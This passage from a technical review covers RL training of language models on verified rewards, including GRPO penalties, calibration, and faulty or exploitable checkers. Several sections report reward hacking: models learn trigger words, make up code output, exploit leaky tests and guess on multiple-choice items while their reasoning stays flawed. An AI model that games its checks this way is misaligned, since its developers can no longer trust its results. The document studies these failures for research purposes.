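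Failures accounted for half of the gain here, but a few per cent at most in the RAFT++ comparison. One likely reason is that Akgül and colleagues never sampled again, so their training lacked the indirect correction for failures that new batches provide in RAFT++.

Training on failures slows the loss of variety but does not always prevent it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a toy problem with three correct answers, where GRPO gradually put nearly all the probability on whichever one started out most likely.

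### How penalties can do damage

A failed attempt often contains good steps. One of the failures on the divisor problem correctly factorises 360 and goes wrong afterwards, but GRPO penalises every token in the attempt equally. A passing attempt with the same factorisation would partly offset this penalty, but if there is none, the model learns to avoid a correct step.

Penalties can also harm alternatives that the model did not even try. Suppose it can continue a solution in three ways, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and each has its own softmax parameter. With a step size of 1, a penalty has these effects:

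| Continuation that failed | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| The first | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| The third | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

Penalising a common mistake spreads probability across the alternatives, but penalising a rare one moves most of the probability to the continuation that is already most likely. In this example it also halves the chance of the second continuation, which may be the right one. Tang and colleagues observed both effects in training, where extra penalties on likely tokens raised entropy and those on unlikely tokens lowered it.

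With exact averages, these effects balance out because the policy seldom samples rare continuations. They may not balance in a finite batch, which can contain many different failures that are each unlikely, and updating several times on the same batch makes the imbalance worse. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that unlikely failures can cause training to collapse, and proposes a method that updates only on successes.

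*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that GRPO can make correct responses less likely. This happens when the failures are improbable and the model represents them much as it represents the successes, so lowering the probability of the failures also lowers that of the successes. Agents that call tools seem particularly vulnerable, since both conditions are common when they do. As training continues, the model becomes less confident in its responses, which strengthens the effect until training breaks down.

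These problems are a practical argument for filtered imitation, or at least for smaller penalties. In Xiong and colleagues' LLaMA runs, REINFORCE with penalties of −1 did worse than plain RAFT. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation system, found that giving failures less weight stabilised reinforcement learning. The system's developers applied rejection-sampling fine-tuning after GRPO, partly because GRPO had made poor use of rare correct attempts.

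### Failures as examples of mistakes

Developers can also use failed attempts without making them less likely. *Learning from Failures* (2026) turns failed attempts into new prompts in which the model has to correct them. It reports better results than strong baselines across 11 benchmarks, including gains in pass@k.

In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used failed attempts to teach a model to judge whether its answers are correct. They argue that self-training on successes makes models overconfident, because the training data contain no wrong answers. Their model still learns to write solutions only from its successful attempts, but it also learns to answer "yes" or "no" when shown a successful or failed attempt and asked whether the answer is correct. The probability of "yes" then serves as its confidence.

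They ran three rounds on MATH with six models and compared the method with STaR. The table shows the calibration error, for which lower is better:

| Model | Before training | STaR | With failures as "no" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
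| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

STaR made calibration much worse in Qwen-3-4B, but it hardly affected the Llama models and slightly improved Qwen-3-8B. Imitating successes therefore harms calibration less consistently than Yeom and colleagues suggest. Adding the failed attempts reduced calibration error in the four larger models and increased it in the two smallest. Compared with STaR, it made all six models better at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones, and five of the six also solved more problems.

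The better calibration did not always carry over to other tests. On grade-school problems, which were not part of the training, Qwen-3-8B had a calibration error of 0.364 when trained with the failures and 0.215 when trained with STaR. The model trained with the failures was still better at ranking good answers above bad ones.

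## Successes that are false: invalid reasoning and faulty checkers

Repeated rounds of training can remove strategies that often fail, but filtered imitation and the policy gradient both reinforce a wrong answer that the checker accepts every time.

One real checker for maths answers accepts a number that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of checker errors. Suppose a model counts carefully in 99% of its attempts at such problems. It gets 20% of these right, and its other counts are too far off to pass. In the remaining 1% of attempts it uses a quick formula whose result is always one too high. Exact imitation of the passes then has this effect:

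| Rounds completed | Attempts that use the formula | Pass rate | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 36.1% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 97.5% | 0.6% |

At the start, the checker accepts only 1.2% of the model's wrong answers. The formula still takes over because it passes more often, which is also why asking replaced gambling in the customer-service example. Penalising failures would not help, because the checker never marks the formula as a failure. Invalid contractions in Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar and the unchecked verdicts that earned a reward in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments could spread in the same way.

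### Random errors shrink the gap

Checker errors do less harm when they occur at random across all answers. Let s be the share of a strategy's attempts that are truly correct. The *false-positive rate*, f, is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and the *false-negative rate*, g, is the chance that it rejects a correct one.

1. Correct attempts that pass make up s(1 − g) of the total.
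2. Wrong attempts that pass make up (1 − s)f.
3. The measured pass rate is the sum, Q = f + (1 − f − g)s.
4. For two strategies, the first f cancels: Q(A) − Q(B) = (1 − f − g) × (s(A) − s(B)).

Random errors therefore multiply the gap between a good and a bad strategy by J = 1 − f − g, known as Youden's index, where f and g are the two error rates. If the rates add up to 1, the gap vanishes because correct and wrong answers pass equally often. If they add up to more than 1, wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, and training favours the worse strategy.

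Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same factor for GRPO. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, adding artificial errors to the checker. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Filtered imitation responds to the ratio of the pass rates, which the two kinds of error affect differently. In this table, the common strategy is truly correct 2% of the time and the better one, which starts with a 1% share, 8% of the time:

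| Random checker errors | Measured pass rates | Gap | Rounds of imitation until the better strategy leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2%, 8% | 6 points | 4 |
| Rejects 30% of correct answers | 1.4%, 5.6% | 4.2 points | 4 |
| Accepts 30% of wrong answers | 31.4%, 35.6% | 4.2 points | 37 |
| Both, at 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 | Never |
| Both, at 60% | 59.6%, 58.4% | −1.2 points | Never |

False negatives remove the same fraction of passes from both strategies, so the ratio stays at 4. False positives add nearly the same number of passes to both, which hides the difference when true successes are rare. If 1% of attempts are correct and the checker accepts 10% of the rest, 91% of the passes are false.

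False positives also harm GRPO more when successes are rare, because they increase the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3, final accuracy was 20.8% without errors, 16.0% when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6% when most were false positives.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, scoring each program by the share of unit tests it passed. They reversed all the test results for some groups of attempts, and drew new errors each time a problem came up. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score from training without errors. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and from 40% it dropped sharply. The uncertainty is larger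 than the small differences at 30% and below. At 20%, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild kind of error. It flips the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability ε, the average update is still 1 − 2ε times the correct one. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of eight failures still gives no gradient when reversed, because all eight attempts get the same reward. But if the checker wrongly accepts just one of the eight, GRPO gives that failure a weight of +2.65 in a group that would otherwise have given no gradient. Plesner and colleagues found a similar difference, although from few runs. With 10% errors, Qwen3 8B finished at 88.3% when they reversed whole groups and 86.3% when they reversed individual attempts, compared with 88.4% without errors.

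Other results that Gupta and Joshi review vary much more. When Ang Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a model that learned more slowly could not catch up.

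Gupta and Joshi attribute some of the disagreement to different uses of the word "noise". Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, who concluded that noisy data is destructive, replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model tended to give, so training repeatedly rewarded the model's existing mistakes. Performance fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

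Entirely random rewards have J = 0 and should teach nothing, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen. The proposed explanations are that GRPO's limit on update size amplifies habits the model already has, that Qwen had seen the test problems before, or that strong models gain from almost any such training.

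### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and recurring checker errors by training two models to add and subtract decimals. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% with an exact checker, and moderate random errors mostly delayed this rise. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word.

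Models rewarded for the word "Certainly" learned to open with it and usually went on to calculate correctly, while those rewarded for "python" learned to write code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with an exact checker. Both words guaranteed a pass, so the difference between them came from the habits that accompanied them. Once nearly every attempt contained "Certainly", nearly all of them passed and GRPO had little training signal left, which explains why accuracy stopped rising.

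The checker's error rate before training did not predict the damage. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept errors in only one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, possibly because it taught the models to aim consistently too high or too low.

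Recurring false negatives were less harmful because they did not reward wrong answers. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off early. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, though in most cases the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

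Ordinary checkers can have triggers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the language model judging the answers readily gave credit for phrases that introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

### What a leaky set of code tests did

Tests for code often accept wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The audit did not show how training on such tests affects a model, so Zhang ran a preregistered experiment on a third collection, MBPP.

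Both arms of the experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on the same 250 tasks, for 400 steps with five random seeds. One arm used the original tests, about three per task. The other used only the roughly 105 extra tests per task that a later project generated. A false pass was a program that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones.

False passes made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. The arm with the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training but scored only 0.2 points lower than the other arm on new tasks, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points for this gap. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the result for one of them does not rule out a moderate rise.

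The odds formula helps explain the flat share. On a given task, wrong and correct programs that always pass have the same pass rate, so training favours neither over the other, and both replace programs that fail. Training therefore preserved the false passes that the model would have produced anyway. Zhang found that untrained models already made the same mistakes.

These errors also differ from Egashira and colleagues' trigger words, which worked on every problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless on another, so there may have been no general strategy to learn. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. There might be more to exploit with larger models or longer tasks.

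About half of the false passes (48%) were wrong programs. The rest had other causes, such as faulty extra tests that rejected acceptable code. Developers can identify many of the tasks prone to false passes before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and marked the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those tasks, 46% of rewarded attempts during training were false passes, compared with 2% on the rest.

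### Guessing among four options

An accurate checker can also reward worthless reasoning if the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 5% of its attempts at a hard question with four options, and always answers correctly when it does. In the other 95% it guesses and is right a quarter of the time. Its pass rate is 28.75%, and 83% of its successes are guesses.

Sound reasoning still becomes more common, because it passes four times as often as guessing. One round of imitation raises its share of attempts from 5% to 17%, and after three rounds it accounts for most of them.

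This calculation assumes that the model can choose to reason soundly. In practice it can only choose to work through the problem, and it may make a mistake. Suppose its reasoning is sound 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time it makes a mistake and usually picks a wrong option designed to match that mistake, so it picks the right option in only 10% of those cases. The model then passes 10% + 9% = 19% of the time when it works through the problem, less often than when it guesses.

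If the model starts by showing its working in half of its attempts, one round of imitation lowers that share to 43%, and lowers the share of sound solutions from 5% to 4.3%. Sound solutions become less common even though every one of them passes, because the model learns the habit of showing or skipping working rather than the exact solution.

With these numbers, working through the problem beats guessing only if the reasoning is sound more than 17% of the time. Converting the question to free-form would remove nearly all the lucky guesses, and sound reasoning even 10% of the time would then be enough. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 convert multiple-choice questions this way or discard them.

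Guo and colleagues kept the multiple-choice format but varied the number and quality of the options. The share of responses with a correct answer but flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. Adding options did not always make training more effective, but using more plausible wrong options did. Qwen2-7B trained on two-option questions scored 47.0% on a ten-option test when the wrong option was the one it had chosen most often, and 39.9% when it was the one it had chosen least often. When the wrong options were weak, the model could find the correct answer by elimination, and its responses became shorter during training.

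### Whether training makes reasoning sounder

Researchers were already concerned about flawed reasoning behind correct answers by 2022, when Uesato and colleagues studied rewards for individual reasoning steps. That year, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reported a manual check of a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers to maths problems. The reasoning was wrong or incomplete in 8% of them overall and in 30% at the highest difficulty. The rate was also about 30% for problems that the model solved only once in 256 attempts, so the rare successes that matter most when rewards are sparse are also the least trustworthy.

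Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on answers alone nevertheless favours sound reasoning. Let α be the pass rate of sound reasoning, β that of flawed reasoning, and c the share of attempts that are sound. In large groups, GRPO's average advantage is

- sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ
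- flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning has a positive advantage whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues conclude that its share must rise, but that step assumes training can adjust soundness directly. In the guessing example α is far above β, yet the share of sound solutions falls, because the habit that produces them passes less often than guessing.

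Their measurements are more encouraging. They had a separate 8-billion-parameter model grade the reasoning several times, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. On two recent AIME competitions, a 32-billion-parameter model rewarded only for correct answers beat its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Under ordinary pass@k, which checks only the answer, the starting model had caught up. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the start of training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial part of its reasoning was still flawed.

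Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changed, and tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. During training, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning on 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient for deriving the answer on 17 tasks. These tests do not measure whether the reasoning is valid, but if the answer does not depend on the reasoning, the model gets no reward for making that reasoning valid.

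The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Many of the puzzles could be solved without written reasoning. On those where both of Yu and colleagues' measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. On such tasks β is close to α, so the reward barely distinguishes good reasoning from bad. A competition problem with an integer answer is much harder to solve by accident. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

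Two other experiments found that models can give answers their reasoning does not support. In *CLARity* (2025), training on multiple-choice answers alone increased the number of responses whose reasoning did not match the chosen option. A model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but still received the reward for using the right format. Models first trained on examples of reasoning stayed coherent.

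### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A *process check* scores the reasoning as well as the result. In the guessing example, a perfect process check would reject every guess, so training would favor working through the problem even if that reasoning were sound only 10% of the time. An imperfect check can be enough. If the model presents its guesses as reasoning and the check accepts flawed reasoning at random, training would favor guessing only if the check accepted more than 62.5% of flawed reasoning.

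The check can introduce recurring errors of its own. Developers often use a *process reward model* for this check, a language model trained to score steps. Gupta and Joshi report that such models tend to reward the style of an argument over its logic. When one supplied the reward for GRPO, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once researchers rephrased the responses. In another experiment, the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on grade-school maths. Using the process reward model only when every attempt in a group had failed avoided this kind of exploitation.

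Process checks also take more work than comparing a final answer with a key. People have to label steps to train a process reward model, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection, are wrong. Setlur and colleagues' method avoids human labels but needs many extra samples. Better checks of the final answer can also lengthen training. Consulting a language model when fixed rules rejected an answer raised accuracy by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

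Yu and colleagues tried two less demanding remedies. One was a short phase of fine-tuning on good examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, which made the answer depend more on the reasoning and made the reasoning easier to verify. The other was to add rewards for those two properties, which had the same effect without the examples and matched the accuracy of training on answers alone.
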